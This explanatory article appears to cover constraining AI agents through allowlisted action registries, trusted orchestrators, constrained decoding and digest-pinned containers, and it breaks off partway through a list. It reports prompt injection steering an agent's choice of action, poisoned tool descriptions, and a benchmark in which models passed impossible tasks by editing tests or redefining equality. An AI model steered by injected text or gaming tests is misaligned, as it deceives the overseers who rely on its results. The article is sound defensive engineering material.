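# Constraining AI agents' tool use with allowlisted commands and pinned execution environments

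## Letting a model choose an action without writing the command

In constrained tool use, an AI agent's language model picks an action by name from a fixed list, and a separate, trusted program looks up the command for that name and runs it. An AI agent is software that lets a language model act, such as by reading files, sending messages or changing settings on a server. In the strictest designs, the model writes no part of the command, and the trusted program also fixes the software environment in which the command runs. Engineers use this design because language models make mistakes and can be misled by text written by strangers. A model that can only choose from a list has fewer ways to do damage than one that can type anything into a terminal.

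### Tool calling

A language model only produces text. To make it act, a developer pairs it with a program that reads the text and does something in response, which is known as tool calling or function calling. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's guide *Function calling* describes five steps. The developer's application sends the model a request along with a list of available tools. The model answers with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and some arguments (the values the tool needs). The application runs the code, then sends the result back, and the model either writes its final answer or makes more calls. For instance, when a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model returns the name `get_weather` with "Paris" as the argument, and the application's code fetches the temperature.

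Most agents repeat these steps many times. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation among agents, describes a loop in which each result is added to the context, the text that the model reads before its next step. The sequence of calls depends on what the context contains, including retrieved documents and the output of other tools, and is not fixed in advance.

Tool calling determines who runs the code, but not how much of it the model writes. Two agents checking a change to a software project might have different tools. One has a shell tool, which accepts any line a person could type at a command prompt. Anthropic publishes a definition of such a tool for `bash`, the common Linux shell, and the developer's application executes the calls. The model might return `pytest tests/`, which runs the project's tests, or the same line with an addition that downloads a program and starts it.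 Both are valid shell text. The other agent has a tool called `run_tests` that takes no arguments, so the model can return only the tool's name.

Shell text is also hard for software to check. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system with two channels. One carries arbitrary shell strings, and the other carries a typed record with an operation from a closed vocabulary, absolute file paths and typed arguments. To check a shell string, software must work out what it would do, and the paper assumes an adversary who disguises commands while keeping them valid. With the typed record, the checker doesn't have to interpret shell syntax.

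The orchestrator is the trusted program that receives the model's choice and decides what runs. (Some authors use that name for an AI model that directs other models, but in this design it is ordinary code.) The orchestrator consults a registry, a table that links each named action to its command, permitted arguments, environment and limits. The gate is the part of the orchestrator that allows or refuses a proposed action. OpenAI's sample code contains a very small gate that maps `get_weather` and `send_email` to two functions and raises an "Unknown function" error for any other name. The two names form an allowlist, which is a list of everything that is permitted. Anything not on the list is refused.

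A sandbox, by contrast, is an operating-system boundary that limits which files, networks and devices a program can reach while it runs. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, includes both kinds of control. It first checks each tool call against a set of rules, which takes less than a millisecond. A privileged background program then installs a list of permitted files and network addresses in the operating system's kernel and pauses any process, including child processes, that goes outside that list. Even a harmless-sounding action like `run_tests` needs this second layer, because it executes whatever code the test files contain, and a coding agent may have just written those files.

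### Confinement and selection integrity

Two properties of such a system are easy to confuse. Confinement means that nothing outside the registry can run, whatever the model outputs. Selection integrity means that an attacker cannot steer which permitted action the model chooses.

Suppose a registry holds `run_tests`, `build_docs` and `publish_release`, and a user asks for the tests. An outsider has added a line to one of the project's text files claiming that maintainers require `publish_release` before every test run. The model reads the line and returns `publish_release`. The gate accepts the name because it is on the list, and the orchestrator runs exactly the command its operators wrote, in the environment they chose. Unfinished software goes out to customers because selection integrity failed, even though confinement held throughout.

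*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for intrusions. The model reads alerts and proposes actions from six types: block an IP address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a custom script from a template. A manager program then writes the command. The designers say this leaves only the choice of action and argument open to attack. They tested the system on 54 alerts from three staged intrusions. In one, an intruder was abusing a valid account, and the fitting response was to disable that user. The model never proposed this and instead proposed blocking the intruder's IP address four times, apparently because the address was the most prominent item in the log.

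Koutidis and colleagues count this as a failure that the closed list contained, which is partly fair because blocking an address was a permitted action. But the block would have left the stolen account usable from another address. No attacker induced the mistake, and the team ran the system in a manual mode in which all 41 proposed actions waited for approval and none reached a machine. The episode is therefore much weaker evidence about enforcement than about how a model chooses within a list.

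The damage a wrong choice can do depends on the most harmful action the model can select. An operator can tolerate a good deal of steering if every action only reads data or runs tests in a throwaway environment, but much less if the list includes deleting files.

### Who might distort the choice

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's aims instead of its user's. Anyone who can write text that the agent will later read, such as a web page, an email or a source file, can attempt it without direct access to the agent. In *Agentao*, a design for an agent runtime, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) attribute the attack to the blurred boundary between instructions and data, which language models receive as one stream of text. Koutidis and colleagues assume that the attacker controls one application's log and the content of some network requests, and that the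 manager program, the model and the operator's workstation are not compromised. Such an attacker cannot edit the registry or the tool descriptions, but can influence which action the agent chooses, the action's arguments, and whether the agent acts at all.

A planted passage can also influence what the agent writes after reading it. *PROVISO* (2026), a method for deciding which proposed actions an agent should commit to, therefore treats everything the agent writes after reading outside material as outside material too, including its own reasoning, so a summary of a poisoned page counts as no more trustworthy than the page. The action-selector pattern prevents this spread by never showing the model the results of actions.

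Someone who supplies tool metadata can influence the model's choice more easily than someone who writes a document it reads. Tool metadata comprises the names, descriptions and argument schemas that the model reads when it chooses, and OpenAI places these definitions in the system message, the part of the input where developers put their standing instructions. Outsiders have this influence only when the operator uses tools that others describe, for example through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Jin and colleagues include tool poisoning, in which a description carries hidden instructions, in their list of threats. A supplier who writes only the description can make the model more likely to choose an action but cannot change the command, which is stored in the registry. A supplier who also runs the tool controls its effects, so a fixed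 tool name guarantees very little about what the tool will do.

Labels on other AI models can play the same role. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) reports a run in which a lead model could delegate work to several helper models whose displayed quality tiers the experimenters had reversed. The user wanted to free disk space with an installed cache-cleaning script, which hid destructive commands behind a "safe mode". The lead model listed the script's folder but did not open the script. It gave the whole job to a helper displayed as a top-tier model but running on Minimax-M2.5, then accepted the helper's report of 476 MB recovered without asking for verification. A single run cannot establish that the label caused the choice, but it does show that one unverified choice can affect an entire task.

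A malicious user hardly needs to persuade the model, because the model is supposed to do what the user asks. The danger is that the user could use the agent to perform an action they could not perform directly. Security engineers call a program that lets others use its authority in this way a confused deputy. The gate can prevent this by taking into account who is asking. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a design in which the checker considers the user's identity and the scope of the session along with the proposed action. A user cannot add entries to the registry, and can supply command text only if an argument allows it.

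The model may also go wrong without an attacker's influence. In another of the staged intrusions, Koutidis and colleagues saw their model correctly propose killing a process but take the target from the wrong field of the alert, an error their argument check is meant to catch. A model might also pursue its own aims. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* covers that case by assuming that the adversary is the agent or someone who has taken it over. This adversary has the widest reach, since it can propose any listed action, with any argument the schema permits, in any order. It can also try to persuade the human who approves exceptions, and the paper warns that "humans are persuadable". The adversary still cannot write the command or change the registry, provided that no listed action edits the registry.

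The gate receives a name and some arguments in all of these cases, so an argument for confinement can ignore who or what caused the output. Selection integrity has to be argued separately for each source of influence, because a system that resists planted documents may still give way to a cleverly worded tool description. The definition of selection integrity doesn't cover a model with its own aims, because there is no attacker to resist. Only the list, the permissions and human review restrain such a model.

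### Older roots

Computer security researchers described the same structure half a century ago. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force on machines shared by people with different security clearances. His panel was worried that a user with legitimate access could write a hostile program. They proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of authorised ones. Anderson required the mechanism that implements it to be tamper-proof, to check every reference, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, a mainframe operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to meet the last requirement.

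The report also discusses systems that only answer queries. Anderson thought such a system could be secure even on the machines of 1972, as long as its users had only the query facilities and could not use them for general programming. An agent restricted to named actions is much closer to such a user than an agent with a shell tool, which can do general programming. Anderson also warned that someone who builds or maintains the query system, or the software beneath it, could leave a hidden trap door, which is still a risk.

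Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), turned experience of this kind into eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduces for a computer security course. Complete mediation reads: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Least privilege asks that every program and user operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. For an agent, that argues for a short registry as well as a strict one. A further principle, fail-safe defaults, explains why the list should name what is permitted. A mistake in such a list tends to refuse something legitimate, and people notice quickly. A mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through, possibly for years. (Saltzer and Schroeder use "confinement" more narrowly, for keeping a borrowed program from leaking the data it works on.)

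SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, has long offered administrators a working version of this approach. The manual for OpenBSD's *sshd*, the server side of SSH, describes an option that ties a login key to one command. When a client connects with that key, the server runs that command and ignores any command the client sent. The manual gives the example of a key that permits only remote backups. Fixing the command confines the client only if other channels are closed too. The manual warns that the client can still ask the server to forward network connections unless the administrator prohibits that separately. The server also keeps the client's original command in a variable, so a script that carelessly passes the variable to a shell would undo the restriction.

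### Measuring steering

A model may pick the action an attacker wants even when no attacker is present, and because models usually generate text with some randomness, the same input can produce different choices on different runs. A measure of steering has to subtract what would have happened anyway:

steering effect = P(target action | manipulation) − P(target action | no manipulation)

Here P is a probability, and both terms need the same model, tasks and list of actions, with only the manipulation removed.

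If a model chooses the target action in 5% of runs normally and in 55% after someone rewrites a tool's description, the steering effect is 50 percentage points, and the target has become 11 times as likely. These two figures give very different impressions, and a reader cannot recover the original rates from either one alone. For example, a rise from 50% to 100% is also 50 points but only a doubling, while a rise from 1% to 11% is also elevenfold but only 10 points. The ratio is undefined when the baseline is zero. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, would be 55% in the original example, including runs in which the model would have chosen the target anyway.

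Reporting the baseline resolves all this. Koutidis and colleagues report one for a different quantity, the share of 200 hostile inputs that their system recognised as hostile. The model alone caught 25.0%, and adding a filter raised this to 94.5%. They call this a gain of 69.5 percentage points. Someone else could call it a nearly fourfold increase, and a reader with both figures can check either claim.

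Ratios are also less precise when the baseline is small. If the 5% and the 55% each come from 100 independent runs, the 95% margin of error on the 50-point difference is about 11 points. The 5% baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%, so even with the 55% held fixed, the ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 34 instead of 11.

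## How a named action becomes a fixed command

When a model returns the name `run_tests`, the orchestrator must start the right process without treating any of the model's text as a command. It looks up the name in the registry, checks the arguments, builds the command from parts the operator wrote, and passes it to the operating system to start. A failure at any step ends the call.

The examples below use a registry with four actions for a software project. `run_tests` takes the name of one of six test suites, and `build_docs` takes one of three output formats. `show_version` takes no arguments. `publish_release` takes one of two channels, beta or stable.

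### Constraining the model's output

Some of the control can happen while the model is still writing. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. In constrained decoding, the software that runs the model works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer and rules out the others. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes the mechanism. A finite-state machine, which is a table of states and the permitted moves between them, keeps track of the text so far, and the software sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity. If z is a token's score and A is the set of tokens allowed at that step, then

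P(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_(j in A) exp(z_j) for a token i in A, and P(i) = 0 for any other token.

If the model has already written `run_` and the only valid answers are the four action names, it can only continue with `tests`.

The formula also shows that ruling out some answers makes all the others more likely. Suppose we treat each answer as a single token, and that an unconstrained model would choose `run_tests` 10% of the time, `build_docs` 6% and `publish_release` 4%. The rest of the time, it would explain that none of the actions fits the request. The constraint raises these probabilities to 50%, 30% and 20%, so a model that would have declined 80% of the time now always acts.

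*Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) examines this problem in tool-calling systems. Restricting a model to the declared tool names eliminates malformed output, which greatly improves accuracy on small models. But the restriction is most likely to remove the option of naming no tool. A registry can avoid this by including an explicit entry such as `no_action`. The opposite can also happen, leaving the model unable to call any tool. Some models mark tool calls with special tags, and *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* points out that the model can't produce those tags if the developer has also imposed a fixed format on its answers.

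OpenAI offers a setting called `strict`, which makes a function call's arguments follow the developer's schema if the schema uses a supported subset of JSON Schema, a standard way to describe structured data. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that a 2024 model with this kind of constraint matched complicated schemas 100% of the time in the company's own tests, while an older model scored below 40%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand such schemas. OpenAI also supports custom tools that accept free-form text, and a shell tool of that kind would again let the model write its own commands.

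Constrained decoding makes valid calls more common, but confinement shouldn't depend on it, because the decoding runs on the model's server, which often belongs to another company. A developer might also turn it off or switch to a model that doesn't support it. The orchestrator therefore has to check the action's name again.

### A registry entry

A complete entry for `run_tests` could look like this:

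```yaml
run_tests:
  version: 4
  description: Run one of the project's test suites and report failures.
  callers: [developer, release_manager]
  arguments:
    suite:
      unit: /work/tests/unit
      api: /work/tests/api
      database: /work/tests/database
      search: /work/tests/search
      billing: /work/tests/billing
      login: /work/tests/login
  program: /opt/tools/bin/pytest
  argv: [pytest, "{suite}"]
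  directory: /work
  environment:
    PATH: /opt/tools/bin:/usr/bin
    HOME: /tmp
    LANG: C.UTF-8
  input: none
  image: tests@sha256:<64 hexadecimal digits>
  limits: {seconds: 600, memory_mb: 2048, processes: 64, network: none}
  success: exit status 0 and at least one test found
  log: [caller, model_output, version, argv, exit_status, seconds]
```

The model receives only the action's name, its description and the six suite names. If it returns `billing`, the orchestrator uses the path listed next to that label, so none of the model's characters end up in the command. The `callers` field lets the gate's decision depend on who is making the request. The `image` and `limits` fields fix the software environment and the resources the process may use.

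Declaring an argument as a string gives it a type but doesn't restrict it, because the model can still write anything there. A fixed set of labels is the tightest restriction, but an action that blocks an IP address can't list every address in advance, so the orchestrator has to parse the value as an address and perhaps refuse certain ranges. File paths need more care. The typed records in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* use absolute paths, which mean the same thing whatever directory a process starts in. Even an absolute path can lead somewhere unexpected if a directory along the way is a link, so the orchestrator should check where the path ends.

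### Starting the process

The following pseudocode shows what the orchestrator does with a call:

```
function handle(model_output, caller):
    call = parse(model_output)
    if call is malformed:
        return refuse("malformed call")

    entry = registry.find(call.name)            # exact match only
    if entry is missing:
        return refuse("unknown action")
    if caller.role not in entry.callers:
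        return refuse("caller not permitted")
    if names(call.arguments) != names(entry.arguments):
        return refuse("wrong arguments")

    values = {}
    for each (name, choices) in entry.arguments:
        label = call.arguments[name]
        if label not in choices:
            return refuse("value not allowed")
        values[name] = choices[label]

    argv = fill(entry.argv, values)             # each slot stays one item
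    write_log("start", caller, model_output, entry.version, argv)
    result = start_process(entry.program, argv, entry.environment,
                           entry.directory, entry.image, entry.limits)
    write_log("end", result.exit_status, result.seconds)
    return report(result, entry.success)
```

Linux starts a program through a system call named `execve`, which takes the program's location, a list of separate strings called the argument vector (`argv`), and a list of environment variables. For the billing suite, `argv` contains `pytest` and `/work/tests/billing`. A shell is a program that reads a line of text, splits it into strings, replaces variables and wildcards, and then uses `execve` to start the programs the line names. If the orchestrator calls `execve` itself, no shell processes the arguments, so a semicolon or a dollar sign inside one is an ordinary character.

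The program still interprets its own arguments once it starts. Many programs, for instance, treat a string that begins with a hyphen as an option, so a free-text argument can change what a program does even when no shell is involved. This can't happen in the example because its six paths are fixed.

The orchestrator also builds the environment from scratch. A new process normally inherits the variables of the process that started it, and some of those variables determine which libraries or configuration files a program loads. The entry above supplies only three variables. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) describes ShellPlan, a program that checks and runs an agent's commands. ShellPlan instead keeps the inherited variables so that commands behave as developers expect, so its security argument has to assume that those variables are trustworthy. Like the example entry, it requires every program to be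 stored outside the agent's workspace, because an agent that could overwrite `pytest` would control what the name runs.

The orchestrator should refuse an unknown name and return a short reason so the model can try again. It should not treat `run_test` as a misspelling of `run_tests`, because then the orchestrator would be choosing the action, and a wrong guess between similar names for harmful actions could do damage.

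The orchestrator writes one log record before the process starts and another after it ends, so a crash in between still leaves a trace. If it can't write the first record, it should not start the process. Records can also be lost when several processes write to the same log at once. The system in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* appended each decision to a shared file, and it lost 9.66% of records with two writers and 31.32% with eight. A file lock and a forced write to disk eliminated the loss, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so an operator could have mistaken an incomplete log for a complete one.

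A successful exit also needs checking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a test runner can report success after finding no tests, so the `success` field above requires at least one test.

More elaborate designs add checks between the registry lookup and the start of the process. The design in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) first converts a proposed action into one standard record, then checks where each field came from and what effect the action would have. It authorises the action only after these checks, then exchanges that authorisation for temporary permission to execute and runs the action through a controlled interface. Checking fields separately helps when an action takes free values. For example, a model might reasonably choose the action `send_email`, but the recipient's address has to come from the user, not from a web page the model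 has read.

### Two systems that use this pattern

Jac, an extension of Python, builds the lookup into the language. *Agent-Native by Design* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) represents a task as a graph whose nodes are steps of work. One of the paper's applications repairs software in four phases: planning, exploring, editing and verifying. After verifying, the model chooses whether to edit again or finish. The runtime (the software that executes Jac programs) sends the model a label and description for each available node. The model returns labels, and the runtime looks up the matching nodes and schedules them. It ignores unknown labels, removes duplicates, and limits the number of nodes to a maximum that the programmer sets.

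The runtime uses the same graph to determine which steps exist and which choices to offer. If a programmer adds a connection from verifying back to exploring, the model can choose exploring and the runtime can execute it. Dantanarayana and colleagues also wrote the application in LangGraph, a popular agent framework, and in that version a programmer has to change three separate declarations to do this. An orchestrator gets the same benefit if it uses its registry to generate the tool definitions it sends to the model, because the two lists then always match.

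Ignoring an unknown label keeps the model inside the graph, but it can hide a mistake. In Jac, a run ends when no nodes are waiting, so if the model returned only unknown labels after verifying, the repair would stop without reaching the finishing node. Recording the ignored labels would let a developer tell this apart from a normal ending. Jac similarly runs only the tools that the programmer supplied, and it converts their arguments to the declared types. Dantanarayana and colleagues note that a value of the right type can still be a wrong answer.

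Airbnb's customer-support assistant, which handles millions of conversations a month, uses a typed tool registry. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company moved from one model that did everything to two. The larger model, called the orchestrator, chooses tools for at most three steps, and the smaller one writes the reply. Each registry entry specifies the tool's schema, when the tool is available, which fields to log, and where safety checks attach. The actions include showing a customer the form for a cancellation or refund, so the registry limits business operations rather than operating-system commands.

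The old system referred to nonexistent actions in 2.14% of about 1,000 replayed conversation turns. With fixed action identifiers and a membership check, the rate fell to zero. Zhao and colleagues explain that this rate covers only replies that reach customers, because the company's software first blocks invalid identifiers and logs those attempts separately. A working check should therefore produce a rate of zero, and little can be inferred from it about how often the model still invents an action.

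The results for choosing among valid items are more informative about the model. When a customer asks about a booking, the assistant may need to display the right reservation. In the old system, only 8.3% of the reservations displayed were correct, and making the selection an explicit tool call raised this to 89.1%. But the share of relevant reservations that the assistant displayed fell from 75.2% to 67.3%. A membership check can't produce the improvement in correctness, because the wrong reservation is also a valid entry.

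If the larger model makes an invalid call, the assistant falls back to a cautious reply based on the information it already has. The fallback cannot introduce a new action, and the log records what triggered it. Airbnb also versions the registry and the model's instructions together. When a tool's schema changes, engineers update the instructions and the checking code together, then test them on copies of real traffic before the changes reach customers. Zhao and colleagues list this coordination as a drawback of the design.

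### Why checking a command string is weaker

In many coding agents, the model writes a line of shell text, a checker inspects it, and the agent passes the same text to a shell if it looks acceptable. All eight products Li studied worked this way. The weakness is that the checker and the shell interpret the text separately. Shell syntax has many rules for quotation marks, line breaks and nested commands, and a checker that gets one of them wrong may approve a line without detecting a command that the shell will run.

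Even when both programs read the line identically, the checker may not account for what the named program will do. Some file-reading utilities have an option that writes a file. Interpreters run whatever code they receive, build tools start compilers and scripts, and a version-control program may start helper programs named in a project's configuration. A list of permitted programs can therefore allow far more than the programs it names, since each may be able to start others that are not on the list.

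ShellPlan reduces this problem while still letting the model write shell text. It accepts a subset of the shell language, converts each line once into a structured plan, checks the plan, and then executes that same plan through `execve`, so no second program interprets the text. For each of 20 common utilities, Li specified which options and arguments ShellPlan permits. ShellPlan does not run interpreters automatically, and it checks a project's version-control settings before starting the version-control software. Approving a command never loosens the sandbox.

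Those specifications took considerable work because each one has to match how the installed version of a utility parses its options. Li's first audit found nine mismatches over whether an option takes the next word as its value. The final audit covered 1,213 options and found no such mismatches. An operator with a registry avoids most of this work because each entry already includes the options and the model can't add any. The operator still needs to know what the chosen program does with the files it finds.

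### Counting the possible calls

The four actions in the example offer 6, 3, 1 and 2 choices of argument, so the model can make 6 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 12 different calls. Information theory measures a choice in bits, where each bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing one of 12 equally likely calls takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. An agent that makes ten calls in a row can produce 12¹⁰ (about 62 billion) different sequences, or about 36 bits.

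If the model can write any 200-character command using the 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard, each character carries log₂ 95, or about 6.57 bits, and the whole command carries about 1,314 bits. A shell would reject most of these strings, so this count overstates the number of useful commands, but the gap is still very large.

With only 12 possible calls, an operator can try each one before deployment and see what it does. Trying every ten-step sequence at one per second would take about 2,000 years, so the operator has to reason about how calls combine. Adding one free-text argument would undo most of the reduction in the model's choices. If `build_docs` accepted a 200-character title, the model would have about 1,314 bits available in that field alone.

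The number of possible calls does not measure how much harm they could do. If the operator replaced `show_version` with an action that deletes the customer database, the number would still be 12.

It also treats each command's effect as fixed, but `run_tests` executes code that the agent can edit. If the agent can write 200 characters into a file that the tests load, it regains the 1,314 bits through that file.

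### Fixed commands that run variable code

The main gap in the design is that the orchestrator can prove it started `pytest` with the approved arguments, but those arguments don't determine what happens next. For this reason, Li's guarantees about which files and processes a command can affect exclude `pytest`, `make` and `npm`. Even without malicious tests, a coding agent might add a faulty cleanup function that deletes the wrong directory, and the test suite would run it.

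The code might do something that no registry entry allows, such as reading a password or contacting another computer. It might also falsify the test result, which matters if `publish_release` depends on a passing run. The available remedies address these two harms to different degrees.

One remedy is to make the build scripts, the test configuration and the project's dependency list read-only, so that the agent can't redefine what "build" or "test" means. But this blocks some legitimate work, such as adding a library that a new feature needs. The program under test also has to remain editable, so running the tests still runs code the agent wrote.

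In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how access to test files affects cheating. They altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions and told models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. With full access to the tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of impossible tasks based on real software projects. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, which worked well against Claude Opus 4.1 because it cheated mainly by editing tests. Models could still recognise a particular test and return the expected answer, or redefine what it means for two values to be equal. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but models also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. These rates are for 2025 models and may not describe current ones, though making tests read-only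 still leaves the same methods available.

Another remedy is to run tests from a copy the agent never touched. *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark for changes that span several software projects, applies an agent's changes to a clean snapshot and supplies the evaluator's tests separately. The procedure in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) is stricter. After the agent's process exits, the evaluator restores any official test files the agent edited, deletes agent-created files that would collide with new tests, and adds the held-out tests. If the held-out tests can't be installed, or the test runner finds no tests, the attempt counts as a failure.

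Even clean tests share a computer with the code they test. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of grading coding agents and finds this weakness in most of them. Some benchmarks run the tests in the container where the agent worked, which may contain altered tools. Others use a separate container but copy in the agent's changes, which can include a file that makes the test runner report success. Running each test in a fresh environment prevents one test from affecting the next. The paper also found that, in one existing task, the first half of a submitted program could replace the file that a later check was about to run.

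SplitBench, a system by Houlamy and colleagues, runs the agent's code in a fresh environment that receives only the inputs for a test. A trusted program outside holds the expected answers and compares them with the outputs. Code that takes over the test environment still can't forge a pass, because the environment doesn't contain the expected answers. The researchers converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks to this form, and the new graders agreed with the old ones on 98.7% of attempts. They then attacked the converted tasks with agents that could read all the grading code but not the answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of the completed attempts. Most of the remaining attacks succeeded because the original tests were too weak to detect a bad solution, which separating privileges can't fix.

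A company could use the same arrangement before a release, but it would have to reorganise its tests. An ordinary test file contains both the input and the expected answer, and SplitBench depends on keeping them apart. Houlamy and colleagues used coding agents for most of the conversion, at a median cost of about $10 per task. They couldn't convert 22 tasks, which shows that some tests don't fit the pattern.

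Isolation limits the damage that faulty or hostile code can do. For example, `run_tests` can execute in a sandbox with no network, no passwords and no access to files outside a temporary copy of the project. Each run needs a new copy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a reused workspace lets one attempt influence the next through generated files, caches, installed software or processes that are still running. Isolation does not ensure that the test result is correct. But for an operator who can apply only one of these remedies, it is usually the best choice, because it limits what the code can do even when nobody has anticipated how the code will misbehave.

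Code that the agent wrote can also influence the output that the sandbox returns. Houlamy and colleagues found an error of this kind in one of their own conversions, where the trusted grader used a number reported by the submitted program to decide how much memory to reserve. A large enough number could have exhausted the host computer's memory. An orchestrator should therefore limit the size of the output and parse it cautiously. Even a perfectly sealed sandbox can return output that contains instructions to the model, unless the design keeps the model from seeing the results.

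## Pinned container images and resource limits

A fixed command guarantees little if the files it uses can change. `/opt/tools/bin/pytest` could later be a different program, or the same program using a different library. The registry entry's `image` field prevents this. Both this field and the `limits` field usually rely on containers. A container is a group of processes that the Linux kernel gives a separate view of files, processes and network connections. It starts from an image, a package containing a filesystem and some default settings.

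### How a digest identifies an image

An image store (engineers usually call it a container registry, which has nothing to do with the orchestrator's registry) keeps an image in several pieces. The layers are archives of files that the container software unpacks on top of one another. The configuration holds defaults such as environment variables and program arguments. A short text called the manifest lists the other pieces by their hashes. The format comes from the Open Container Initiative, or OCI, an industry standards group, and a shortened manifest looks like this:

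```json
{
  "schemaVersion": 2,
  "config": {"digest": "sha256:5c1e...", "size": 7023},
  "layers": [
    {"digest": "sha256:a94b...", "size": 29536818},
    {"digest": "sha256:07d2...", "size": 1184302}
  ]
}
```

The image's digest is the hash of this text:

image digest = SHA-256(manifest), where the manifest contains SHA-256(configuration), SHA-256(layer 1), SHA-256(layer 2) and so on.

If someone changes one byte in the second layer, that layer's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If they also update the manifest to match, the manifest's own hash changes. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the manifest's hash, which is 64 hexadecimal digits, identifies every file in the image. Under the OCI rules, software that downloads a piece of the image should return an error if the piece doesn't match its expected hash.

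Most people refer to images by tags, such as `tests:latest`, which are only labels attached to digests. mkdev's *The Standards Behind the Modern Container Images* shows this in a web server image, where an index file lists the tag `2.4.48` beside a digest. Anyone with permission to write to the image store can attach the same tag to another digest, and attackers have done this to real projects. A registry entry that used the tag would then run different files, even though nobody had edited the entry.

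Many images come in versions for different processors. An index, which Quarkslab's *Digging into the OCI Image Specification* also calls a "fat manifest", lists one manifest per platform and has its own digest. Pinning the index fixes the files for each platform, but an Intel server and an ARM laptop will still run different files. To pin a single set of files, the operator has to pin one platform's manifest or specify the platform along with the index.

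Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, built a check of this kind into a system where teams of AI agents develop software. The system's evaluator tests the finished software in a container on one specified platform. It accepts an image reference only if it consists of `sha256:` followed by 64 hexadecimal digits, and it records a specific status when an image fails the check. The pattern excludes tags, but a mistyped digest would pass and cause an error only when the container software looked for the image. The evaluator can also run tests as an ordinary process on the host, so readers need the run's record to know which method produced the results.

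### Origin and safety

A signature is needed to show who built an image, because a digest doesn't reveal this. The OCI specification describes images as "verified by hash, trusted through a signature". *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2026) presents a service that signs images as part of an automated build. For each image, the service creates a single-use key and a short-lived certificate that ties the key to a logged-in user. It signs the digest, deletes the key and records the event in a public log that accepts only additions. It also signs a list of the image's components and a provenance record, which documents how the image was built.

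Before running the image, the deployment site checks that the signature matches the digest, that the signer is on its list of authorised people, that the log records the signing, and that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. The first check catches an image altered on its way to the site, but an attacker who steals an authorised person's identity passes all four. Fotiou and colleagues rely on someone inspecting the log to notice such a theft, which can take as long as the interval between inspections. A site can also refuse any image until its log entry reaches a certain age, but this delays urgent security fixes too. These conclusions come from an analysis of the design and assume that the certificate authority and the log are secure.

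For a pinned image, the signature matters most when someone adds the digest to the registry. After that, the digest alone ensures that the same files run.

Someone still has to examine an image's contents, because neither a digest nor a signature makes the image safe. An honest engineer can sign an image that contains a vulnerable library, and pinning the image by digest then ensures that every run uses that library.

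### What a pin leaves open

The digest covers only what is in the image. When the orchestrator starts the container, it mounts the `/work` directory, which holds the project's files, and the agent may have edited those files just before. The orchestrator also has to set the environment variables. *GlucoAgent* (2026), a system that runs short programs to forecast blood glucose, fixes the search path, the seed for Python's hashing and the settings that limit numerical libraries to one thread.

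Programs can also download software after the container starts, but this is fragile. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw it fail in AOS-Bench, which tests how agents handle a stream of tasks on one machine. Codex, one of the agent programs they tested, tried to install Node.js in every new container. On one image, all 29 attempts failed because the image's package sources conflicted with the source for Node.js. The other agent programs didn't install Node.js and ran on the same image without trouble.

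The usual remedy is to download everything while building the image. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), another agent benchmark, does this so that the agent can work offline. The operator then has to pin the finished image, because the same build instructions may not work twice. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 87 tasks to measure how much written procedures help agents. When *SkillsInjector* (2026) tried to run those tasks offline in its own containers, 18 failed. Some builds depended on outside servers or particular tool versions that weren't reliably available, and other tasks needed live services while they ran.

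An ordinary container also uses the host's kernel, which isn't part of the image. Updating that kernel therefore affects every container on the host, even those run from pinned images.

Finally, a pinned image keeps its old flaws until the operator updates the pin. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured a similar delay in products that isolate agents' code. The developers of the underlying isolation engines typically released a fix on the day they disclosed a flaw, but some products that pin a version of those engines took more than 471 days to adopt a fixed one. In one product, e2b, the default version for customers who run it themselves hadn't changed for 399 days. These products pin version numbers rather than image digests, but an operator who never updates a digest will have the same problem.

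### Updating a pin without the model

An operator therefore needs a routine for replacing digests, and the model shouldn't be able to start it. For the example registry, it could work like this:

1. A scheduled job rebuilds the image on a machine the agent can't reach, using build instructions the agent can't edit.
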